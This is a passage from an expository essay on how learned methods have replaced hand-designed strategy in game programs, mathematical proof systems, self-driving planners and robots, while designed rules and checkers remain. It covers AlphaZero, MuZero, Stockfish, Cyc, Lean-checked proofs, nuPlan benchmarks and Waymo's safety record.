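Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.9 and move B 0.1, and c is 1. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 91 times with an average of 0.50, and B 9 times with an average of 0.52. A now scores 0.50 + 0.9 × 10/92, or about 0.60, and B scores 0.52 + 0.1 × 10/10 = 0.62, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, it may end up with 1,000 of the 1,600 simulations that AlphaGo Zero ran per move. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards 0.625 for B and 0.375 for A. The improved network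 makes the next search stronger, which in turn provides better targets for the network. The loss for each position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term compares the predicted result v with the actual result z. The second compares the network's move probabilities p with the search's proportions π, added up over all moves.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The improvement came from changes to the network's design as well as from removing human knowledge. In tests on a fixed set of games, a residual network improved play by over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging the policy and value networks added around another 600 points.

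AlphaGo Master allows a closer comparison, because it used the same learning algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features and rollouts. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11. The team also trained a network with Zero's architecture to imitate human players. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one did, but within a day of training the self-taught program was the stronger player.

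### From one game to many, and from given rules to learned ones

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It dropped the rotations and reflections that AlphaGo Zero had used to augment its data, because chess and shogi lack those symmetries. It still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40, though it had learned from more than four times as many games.

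In chess, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish 8, drew 72 and lost none. Critics objected to the match conditions, including the fixed minute per move and Stockfish's small memory for storing positions. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, so the conditions alone probably do not explain the first result.

*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. DeepMind used the same method for each game but trained a separate network for each one. People still wrote each game's rules into the search and chose how to encode its boards and moves.

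*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the rules inside the search with three learned functions. The first turns the board or screen into a set of numbers called an internal state. The second predicts the next state and any immediate reward from a state and a possible move. The third predicts good moves and the eventual outcome from a state. The researchers trained all three jointly, and the training did not require the internal states to describe the board.

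MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also matched a search that used a perfect simulator when given up to 10 seconds per Go move, about 100 times longer than in training. But the real rules still determined who won each training game and which moves were legal at the start of each search, so MuZero had to learn only what would happen in between.

| Program | What it removed | Result | Computing |
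|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Nothing: people designed the evaluation and the search | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ | About 200 million positions a second in play |
| AlphaGo (2015) | Hand-written evaluation | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 | 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors in play |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, designed features and rollouts | Beat the version that defeated Lee Sedol 100–0 | 4.9 million training games; 4 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) in play |
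| AlphaZero (2017) | The symmetries of Go and most tuning for one game | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish 8 | 5,000 TPUs to generate training games and 64 to train the networks |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules inside the search | Matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go | 1 million training steps; 800 simulations per move |

### Stockfish: a learned evaluation in a designed search

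The strongest chess program is still Stockfish. In 2020 its developers gave it a neural network to evaluate positions, but they kept the alpha-beta search and many of its shortcuts. Silver and colleagues had observed in the AlphaZero paper that alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with those using faster, hand-written evaluations. Stockfish overcame this with a very small network designed for speed. The network's first layer adds up stored numbers for each piece and the square it occupies. A move changes only a few of these, so the program subtracts the numbers for the piece's old square and adds those for the new one instead of recalculating the whole sum.

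The network learned partly from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The developers trained the network in Stockfish 14 on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated and billions more that Stockfish had evaluated itself. They removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 16.1, but have since added hand-designed inputs to the network. Stockfish 18 introduced inputs that describe threats between pieces, and Stockfish 19 added others for pairs of pawns, which increased its strength. A network this small has little capacity to learn such relations without help, so designed inputs may remain useful as long as speed matters.

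The main contest between chess programs is the Top Chess Engine Championship. Leela won two of its seasons in 2019 and 2020, but Stockfish has won every season since. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that Stockfish beat Leela 57.5–42.5 in the 2025 final. Leela did not reach the final of the season that ended in April 2026. Stockfish won that final 59–41 against Reckless, another program that combines alpha-beta search with a small network, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela is strong enough to win some events, such as the tournament described in Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*, where it finished a point ahead of Stockfish.

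The comparison depends on hardware, since Leela's large network needs graphics processors while Stockfish runs on ordinary CPUs. Still, a 57.5% score equals a lead of only about 50 Elo points. The two programs combine designed and learned parts in quite different ways but are nearly equal in strength, and neither relies on a hand-written evaluation any more.

### What search contributes

AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it played the move to which its network gave the highest probability. The network alone was nearly as strong as the program that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144 and used 176 graphics processors.

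Chess networks can also play very well without search. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights on 10 million games whose positions Stockfish had scored. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The scores it learned from came from Stockfish's search, just as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search. Such networks need less search during play largely because search was used to train them.

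Experiments with MuZero on Atari video games show how much a learned system can gain from search during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the program on Ms. Pac-Man with a standard method that learns without search, it improved more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. After training, search helped less on Atari than in Go. Across the 57 Atari games, performance stopped improving after about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because MuZero predicted video games less accurately than board positions.

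Sutton regards search and learning as general methods that improve with more computation. This fits AlphaZero's tree search, which needed almost no changes between chess, shogi and Go. But people wrote the formula for choosing which branch to explore, and a search needs a way to predict the results of moves. MuZero's version also does not directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker. Stockfish's search contains more chess knowledge, since several of its shortcuts depend on the value of captured pieces or on whether a move gives check. It seems best to count looking ahead as general and to judge each search by what else people have put into it.

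### Cyc: general knowledge written by hand

Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat launched in 1984, was the largest attempt to write down the rules people use in everyday life, which are far more numerous and less exact than the rules of chess. Its staff entered facts and rules in formal logic, and a reasoning program combined them to reach new conclusions. Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat thought such statements were too obvious to appear even in children's encyclopedias. According to a summary in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the plan was to enter enough of them for the system to start learning by reading and doing its own scientific experiments.

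In 1986 Lenat estimated that building the Cyc system would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work. In *Cyc*, Liu puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence that the system became generally intelligent. Liu also criticises the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp.

Cyc found commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. The example also shows why Cyc was so hard to finish. The rule makes sense in an office but not on a train, and most everyday rules have similar exceptions.

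Cyc's sympathisers explain its outcome in different ways. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, does not expect anyone to use Cyc in place of a language model, but argues that machines still need to represent and reason about common sense, as Lenat wanted. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a magnificent experiment and thinks it showed the limits of logic as the only framework for knowledge. Lenat's last proposal, in a 2023 paper with Marcus, was to combine Cyc's kind of reasoning with language models.

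Part of Lenat's premise now looks wrong, because language models have picked up a great deal of common sense from text, including the difference between peanut butter and tables, even though authors rarely state it outright. Cyc also had no equivalent of game results to learn from. A chess program that overvalues its knights loses games, and training can correct the fault, but Cyc's staff had no such automatic test to find which of 30 million rules were wrong.

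### Mathematics with a proof checker

Mathematical proofs can be tested with a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before by fixed logical rules. Lean, the best-known proof checker, requires people or AI systems to write the proof in a formal language. This takes more work than writing it in English, but the result does not depend on how convincing the proof sounds.

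DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combined a language model with a symbolic engine, a hand-written program that deduces everything it can from a diagram. Many geometry problems need an extra point or line that the question doesn't mention, and the language model learned to suggest these from about 100 million examples. The researchers generated the examples by running the engine on random diagrams, without using any human proofs. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, the engine solved 14 by itself, 18 with hand-written rules for adding points and lines, and 25 with the language model. The learned method for adding points and lines therefore did better than the hand-written one, though the system still used hand-written rules for deduction.

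AlphaProof, also from 2024, used a method based on AlphaZero to search for proofs in Lean. DeepMind used a language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, which gave AlphaProof tens of millions of formal statements to practise on. A mistranslated problem could still be useful, because AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving the resulting statement. AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, scoring 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result. TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) notes that the calculation took several days and that people first had to translate the problems into formal notation.

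A year later, systems from Google and OpenAI worked in ordinary language. South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold* describes them as general-purpose reasoning models. Each solved five of the six problems, and Olympiad graders marked Google's solutions, according to Dawn. People no longer had to translate the problems but did have to read the proofs. *AIs score top marks in mathematics* (Wilkins, 2025) notes that the change raised concerns about how to verify the results.

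In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported perfect scores on that year's Olympiad problems (The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*). Xiaohongshu said that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the Olympiad's official judging process. Human graders can check solutions to six contest problems, but checking a long research proof can take specialists months.

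### The Navier–Stokes proof

Proof checkers served that purpose again in September 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The proof shows that, under these equations, a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which no real fluid can do.

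OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company obtained its proof. About 10,000 agents, each running the same language model, found the proof in 88 hours. They could run code, read stored web pages and message one another. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. AlphaProof, by contrast, used Lean to judge attempts throughout the search.

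No one at OpenAI wrote a strategy for the proof, but people guided the work:

- They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always behave smoothly, and others to prove the opposite.
- They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these, on the Euler equations for fluids without friction, in about 50 hours.
- They then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
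- They used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on to others.

People supplied more of the mathematics in the work of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Scientific American, they built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and used Anthropic's language models to explore possibilities. In August they proved a version of the Euler result and checked it in Lean. According to The Next Web, they published preprints on the Euler equations and two related systems, with Lean versions that anyone can check by machine. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing about their method, but OpenAI denies having seen their work.

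Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in OpenAI's result. Lean does not check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, so a person still has to compare the two, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

### Why the rules outlasted the strategy

In these games and in mathematics, people still supply exact rules and checkers but have largely stopped writing strategy by hand. This is probably because a learning system can correct a bad strategy only if a reliable check shows that it failed. A small error in the checker does much more damage than a small error in the strategy. Suppose a system makes a million attempts at hard theorems, 10 of them correct, and the checker wrongly accepts one false proof in 10,000. It will accept about 100 false proofs along with the 10 correct ones, so roughly 91% of the rewards will go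 to mistakes. Training on those rewards would teach the system to produce more false proofs.

A reliable check can be separate from the search. In MuZero, the real rules settled the results of games while a learned model handled the moves in between, and OpenAI's agents wrote their proof before Lean checked it. If this explanation is right, designed rules should last where people can state exactly what counts as success, and should be easier to replace where they only approximate it, as Cyc's rules did. Stockfish is a partial exception because its search still uses approximate shortcuts. These remain because they save time, and its developers use the results of millions of test games to decide which ones are worth keeping.

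## Driving and robots: learned control with designed checks

Many developers of self-driving cars let a learned model propose what the car should do, then have a separate validation layer check the proposal before the car acts on it. They combine the two because a car cannot learn on public roads by failing millions of times, as a chess program can by losing games, and because nobody has defined good driving as exactly as the rules of chess define a win. Developers disagree about how much of the model people should design and how useful such checks are.

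### A van cuts in

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second, about 43 km/h, when a van in the next lane starts to move in front of it. In the classical pipeline, the car first records the scene with sensors, usually cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A detection stage draws a box around the van. A tracking stage links the boxes from successive moments and finds that the van is moving sideways at half a metre per second. A prediction stage extends this movement, so if the van is one metre from the lane line, it is predicted to cross in two seconds. A planning stage then selects a slower path, and a control stage converts the path into braking and steering.

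Planning often happens in several steps. *Spatial Intelligence of a Self-driving Car and Rule-Based Decision Making* (2023) describes a rule-based planner that chooses a route, then a manoeuvre, then the shape of the path, and finally the speed along it. When a car with this kind of planner drives incorrectly, engineers can identify the rule that did not work as expected.

A rule for speed can be a single formula. The Intelligent Driver Model, which traffic researchers published in 2000, sets the car's acceleration to

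a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²].

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed and s the distance to the vehicle ahead. People choose the acceleration limit a, the exponent δ and the safety margin s*. With a at 1 m/s², v₀ at 15 m/s, δ at 4 and s* at 20 metres, the car accelerates at 0.34 m/s² if the nearest vehicle in the lane is 40 metres ahead. Once the van is in the lane 10 metres ahead, the last term rises from 0.25 to 4, and the car brakes at 3.4 m/s². But the formula accounts only for vehicles that an earlier stage has placed in the lane. If the prediction stage misses the cut-in, the car keeps accelerating until the van is over the line.

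An end-to-end driver works without the box or the formula. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple one built at NVIDIA. Its network takes in images from one or three cameras, the car's current speed and acceleration, and a navigation command such as a turn or a lane change. It outputs 15 points for the car to pass through over the next three seconds, and it learns by imitating recorded driving. When the van moves across, the image changes, and if the network has learned from enough similar scenes, it places the 15 points closer together, so the car brakes. No part of the network is designed specifically to find vans. The network can also use details that a box leaves out, such as the angle of the van's front wheels, but it receives no earlier images, so it has to estimate the van's movement from a single moment. A hand-written,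 rule-based controller then turns the 15 points into steering and braking.

### From ALVINN to the planning contest of 2023

End-to-end driving is older than many of the pipelines it now competes with. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a small network that steered a van at about half a metre per second along a path through a wooded part of the campus. It took in a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and readings from a laser range finder. In 2016 engineers at NVIDIA trained a convolutional network to steer from camera images, using about 72 hours of driving. Both networks only steered. Teams whose vehicles also had to handle junctions and other traffic, as in DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge, relied mainly on designed pipelines.

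By 2023 many researchers expected learned planners to handle varied traffic better than rule-based ones. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested this on nuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,300 hours of real driving. nuPlan tests planning alone by giving every planner a detailed map and the correct position of each road user. In its closed-loop tests, the planner controls a simulated car for 15 seconds, so its mistakes affect the situations it faces later. A score out of 100 combines safety, progress, comfort and obedience to the speed limit, and an at-fault collision usually reduces the score for that scene to zero.

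When other vehicles reacted to the planner, the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72, while the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old, scored 77. Dauner and colleagues then extended the formula into a planner called PDM-Closed, which scored 92. PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions across the lane. It simulates each path for four seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps a constant velocity. It then follows the path with the best score, or brakes hard if even that path leads to a collision within two seconds.

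The associated contest also gave marks for open-loop prediction, in which a planner forecasts what the human driver did but does not control the car. Learned planners were good at this, so the team's winning entry, which beat 24 others, added a learned network that adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car's controller used only the first two seconds, so the network raised the prediction score while the rules alone determined how the car drove.

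The learned planners predicted human driving well but did not drive well because they had only learned to copy people. A small error moves the car to a position where human drivers were rarely recorded, and there the planner makes a larger error. In one example, a planner that closely predicted the human path began to extrapolate its own errors within half a second of taking control and eventually left the road.

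### What has happened since

Learned planners caught up once they were trained by trial and error. *CaRL* (2025) describes a planner trained by reinforcement learning in simulation with a simple reward. It was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both of the benchmark's traffic settings, one with recorded vehicles that ignore the car and one with simulated vehicles that react to it. Another system, GIGAFLOW, was trained entirely by self-play, without nuPlan's recordings.

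| Planner | How it plans | Recorded traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN | Imitates human drivers | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Applies one formula | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (2023) | Scores 15 candidate paths by rules | 93 | 92 |
| CaRL (2025) | Learned by trial and error | 94 | 93 |
| GIGAFLOW (2025) | Learned by self-play | Not reported | 94 |

The benchmark also favoured rule-based planners. Its reacting vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so they keep to the middle of the lane and respond only to the vehicle ahead. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with vehicles controlled by a model trained on real traffic. Recorded human driving then scored 94.3 on randomly chosen scenes, up from 75.9, so the original traffic had lowered the score of ordinary human driving. On a set of difficult scenes, PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3,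 while a learned planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7 and overtook it. PDM-Closed still led on the random scenes, by 90.6 to 88.5.

PDM-Closed had another advantage, since it chooses a path using a formula that closely resembles the one the benchmark uses to score it. The 2023 result still showed that imitation was a poor way to train a planner and that researchers had neglected to compare their networks with simple rules, but it did not show that rules handle complicated traffic better.

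Rule-based planners have improved too. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes one that can change its planned route as it drives, which PDM-Closed cannot, and reports that it does significantly better than PDM-Closed and recent hybrids. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a planner trained through self-play tends to overfit to the opponents it trained with. The system in that paper drives with a rule-based planner and switches to the learned one only when every rule-based path would crash, leave the road or make no progress.

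### How much a check is worth

The best evidence about validation layers comes from an experiment that tested driving with and without one. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines PDM-Closed with FlowDrive*, a learned planner with some post-processing. At every step, each planner proposes a path. A shared checker, which again assumes that other road users keep a constant velocity, rejects any path that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. A hand-written formula then picks the better of the remaining paths. If the checker rejects both, the car makes an emergency stop.

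| Version | Score in reacting traffic | At-fault collisions in 1,118 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Both planners, no checker | 92.8 | 40 |
| PDM-Closed with the checker | 92.4 | 17 |
| FlowDrive* with the checker | 93.4 | 15 |
| Both planners with the checker | 94.2 | 16 |

The checker prevented more than half of the collisions. Using two planners did not make the car safer, but it improved the driving because the planners tended to fail at different moments. At least one proposal failed the check in 0.70% of steps, but both failed in only 0.12%, so the car could usually take the other path instead of stopping.

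Part of the checker's benefit came from stronger braking. Each planner originally had its own check, which worked only at low speed and braked half as hard, and with those checks each planner had 25 collisions. Of the 16 collisions that remained, Le Large and colleagues attribute ten to faults in the benchmark that no planner could have avoided, and four to perception noise and the assumption of constant velocity. Because the checker relies on that assumption to forecast motion, it fails when a van swerves suddenly.

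The combination helped most in 80 unusual scenes from a harder benchmark, where it scored 54.1, compared with 44.1 for FlowDrive* and 42.7 for PDM-Closed. In scenes with crashed cars blocking the road, each planner scored zero alone and the two together scored 29.8, though there were only ten such scenes.

### Waymo: learned parts with readable outputs

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its early cars used many specialised modules, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to recognise when a traffic light turned green. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, writes that maintaining so many modules becomes impossible as the service grows. Waymo now prefers a few large models, which can learn what matters from the data instead of relying on "brittle human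 priors".

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes three main parts of a driving system. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and reacts quickly. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images, interprets rare situations. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, it can prompt the car to turn around. A world decoder uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car.

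The parts pass learned vectors to one another, and training adjusts all of them to reduce the error in the final output. In *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. When the van cuts in, the vector representing it can include any information that proved useful in training, such as the angle of its wheels, even though nobody specified it.

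Besides the vectors, which preserve detail for the decoder, the encoder produces outputs that people and ordinary programs can read, including a list of objects and the layout of the road. Waymo uses these to check the car's plans, run simulations efficiently and score the driving. Engineers can also use them to test the encoder, for example by checking whether it found six pedestrians in a scene known to contain six.

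Before the car follows a path, a separate validation layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it. People specify these constraints, but Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, so the check is partly learned too. How much safety it adds depends on whether it fails independently of the driving model. Waymo calls the layer independent but also says that the encoder's readable outputs support validation on the road. If the layer relied only on those outputs, it would miss the van whenever the encoder did.

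Waymo rejects what it calls pure end-to-end driving, in which one network turns raw images into steering commands, because engineers cannot easily find out how such a network reaches a decision or prove that it is safe. Dolgov considers a single network easy to start with but far from adequate for full autonomy at scale. Understanding AI adds that large language-based models can respond slowly and misjudge the positions of objects. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. The article gives no figures to support this, but notes that strict safety standards would favour Waymo, whose main advantage over newer rivals is its long record of testing.

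Waymo objects to a system without separate parts, and its objection has little to do with hand-written driving rules. Dragomir Anguelov, who leads research at Waymo, favours a few large components trained end to end, but sees no consensus yet on whether a single component would be best.

### The case for one network, and NVIDIA's arbiter

Tesla used a modular system until a few years ago. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that system was much easier to debug, but that writing down human values was very difficult. For example, a driver who meets a deep puddle may cross briefly into an empty oncoming lane. To write a rule for this, engineers would have to weigh the discomfort of the puddle against the small risk of a head-on collision, while a network can learn the trade-off from many drivers' choices.

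Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, makes a similar argument about unusual situations. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in events that nobody anticipated, whereas people stay safe by driving more cautiously when they are unsure what comes next (Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026). Wayve says it has tested its system in hundreds of cities without first mapping the roads or writing code for local conditions. If this holds up in service without a safety driver, Wayve would have a large economic advantage over a company that maps each city.

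Wayve and Tesla both have reasons to emphasise how simple their designs are. Wayve has raised $2.8 billion and wants to license its system to carmakers, and optimism about self-driving has lifted Tesla's share price. Understanding AI suggests that both companies play down how modular their systems are, and notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Nissan plans to sell a van with Wayve's system, but Nissan's technology chief told Reuters that it is hard to see how the system makes decisions.

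At an industry event in September 2026, NVIDIA described a design with two complete planners, one classical and the other a learned "reasoning" system. Each produces a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one in real time. The learned system comes from a model with 34 billion weights, which NVIDIA compresses to about 2 billion so that it can run in a car. The two-planner design is close to the one Le Large and colleagues tested, but their result doesn't show how well NVIDIA's version works. NVIDIA sells the chips on which carmakers would run both systems. Nikkei Business's *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (2026), a sponsored report on the event, also quotes a PwC consultant who says the mainstream approach is to combine rules for safety limits with end-to-end AI for judgment.

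### What more data buys

Supporters of learned driving expect it to improve steadily with data and compute, as language models have. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, using 447,000 hours of human driving. Their transformers predicted the movements of up to eight road users at once, and the error fell as a power of the training compute. When the models drove in simulation, failures also fell roughly as a power of compute. A scene counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

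The study also suggests that more data could come from observing other road users. A model trained only on their recorded movements learned to predict the Waymo car's movements fairly well. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two to three miles of recorded driving by Waymo's own drivers.

Naumann and colleagues' experiment at NVIDIA had a less encouraging result. They trained their camera-based network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Its predictions kept improving, but each further gain required more data. By their estimate, reducing the final error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and reducing it by 5% would take 273,000. A larger image network needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's best result. But when the networks drove in a simulator, on two motorway scenes with little traffic, their driving stopped improving after 256 hours of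 training data, and they left the road about once per kilometre.

The two studies differ in many ways, and it is hard to say which difference matters most. Waymo's models received the positions of road users, traffic lights and lane lines from a perception system, along with five seconds of history. NVIDIA's worked from images of a single moment. The simulator's images may also have looked unlike real ones, although altering the training images to reduce this gap did not help. Waymo's result is therefore good evidence that learned planning scales, but not that a single network from camera to steering would scale as well. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports a power law for imitation-trained drivers in simulation, with collisions falling as the number of training scenes grows.

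Practice in simulation may remove the plateau. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) first trained a small "teacher" network by self-play, giving it the exact position of everything around it. They then trained a larger "student" network that received only images of a simplified world where every vehicle is a plain box. The student controlled all the cars in a scene, and the teacher supplied the right path for each situation that resulted, so the student learned to recover from its own errors, which recordings of good driving rarely show. Finally, they adapted the student's image-processing part to real photographs and left its planning part unchanged.

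On a photorealistic benchmark, this network scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same kind of network trained on human driving. It did much better on scenes of medium difficulty but worse on the easiest and the most extreme. It used no human paths as training targets, but people wrote the reward, with terms for collisions, leaving the road and comfort. A conventional controller turned the network's paths into steering and braking.

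### Crash figures and recalls

Waymo has the longest driverless record. An independent study in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, covered about 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Austin was an exception, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). In Waymo's own analysis, which covers 271 million miles and counts only crashes with injuries, its cars had 82% fewer crashes than comparable human drivers, or 841 crashes avoided, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had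 about 1,025.

The same cars have made mistakes that few people would make. In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. One car drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, but California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide while it worked on a fix. CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that Waymo issued a recall after several incidents in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones.

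The other recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. A Waymo car obeyed the officer until something blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that federal investigators are examining why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after a software update meant to prevent it.

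Waymo has not said which part of its system failed in the closed lanes, but the validation layer did not stop the cars from entering them. A path through a closed lane can be smooth, physically possible and free of any predicted collision. To reject it, a checker has to detect that the lane is closed, which takes the same ability to interpret cones, signs and police cars that the driving model lacked. Designed checks work best against dangers that are easy to define, such as an imminent collision. Waymo's temporary remedy was also a designed rule, a crude one that bars the cars from freeways.

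These figures show that one company's complete service is safer than human driving by most measures, but not which architecture is best, because the companies differ in much more than architecture. Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and detailed maps, and drive only in areas the company has chosen. Tesla's rely on cameras, and most people who use its system drive wherever they like and are told to watch the road and take over when necessary.

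Supervision distorts the comparison most. Suppose system A makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and a human supervisor catches 99% of these errors, so it crashes once per million miles. System B has no supervisor and makes a dangerous error every 500,000 miles, each of which causes a crash. B crashes twice as often as A, although it makes one fiftieth as many errors. Even without supervision, a lower crash rate could come from better sensors or easier roads.

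A fair test would compare two architectures in the same car, with the same sensors, maps and training data, on the same roads. Waymo has presumably run something like this in private. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and deploy but that he would not call either technology safer. Even a clear win for Waymo would not be evidence that hand-engineering beats learning, because Waymo's driving model is learned and trained as a whole.

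### Robots: from images and instructions to movement

A classical robot putting a mug in a sink uses a chain of programs much like the car's. A detector finds the mug, and another program estimates its position and orientation. A grasp planner chooses where the fingers should go, and a motion planner searches for a series of joint angles that moves the arm without hitting anything. This works well in factories, where engineers know every part in advance. Homes are harder, because the mug may have an unfamiliar shape, be half hidden behind a plate, or be made of glass that a depth camera cannot measure.

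A vision-language-action model replaces most of this chain with one network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text from the web, so it already contains some information about objects such as mugs before it is trained to control an arm. Web training helped Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) succeed in 62% of tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which lacked that training.

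In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 on cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had never been. With training data from about 100 homes, it did nearly as well as a version that had also trained in the test homes. In an independent test of an earlier model from the company, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of everyday tasks in their laboratory and found that it got a little over 40% of the way through a task on average. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a set of 50 long household tasks in simulation, the winning entry scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. These tests are too different to rank the models, but in all of them the robots were much less reliable than self-driving cars.

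People still design the lowest level of control in most of these systems. π0.5 sends target positions to its joints 50 times a second, and a simple controller drives each joint towards its target. A standard version sets the turning force to

k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × speed of rotation,

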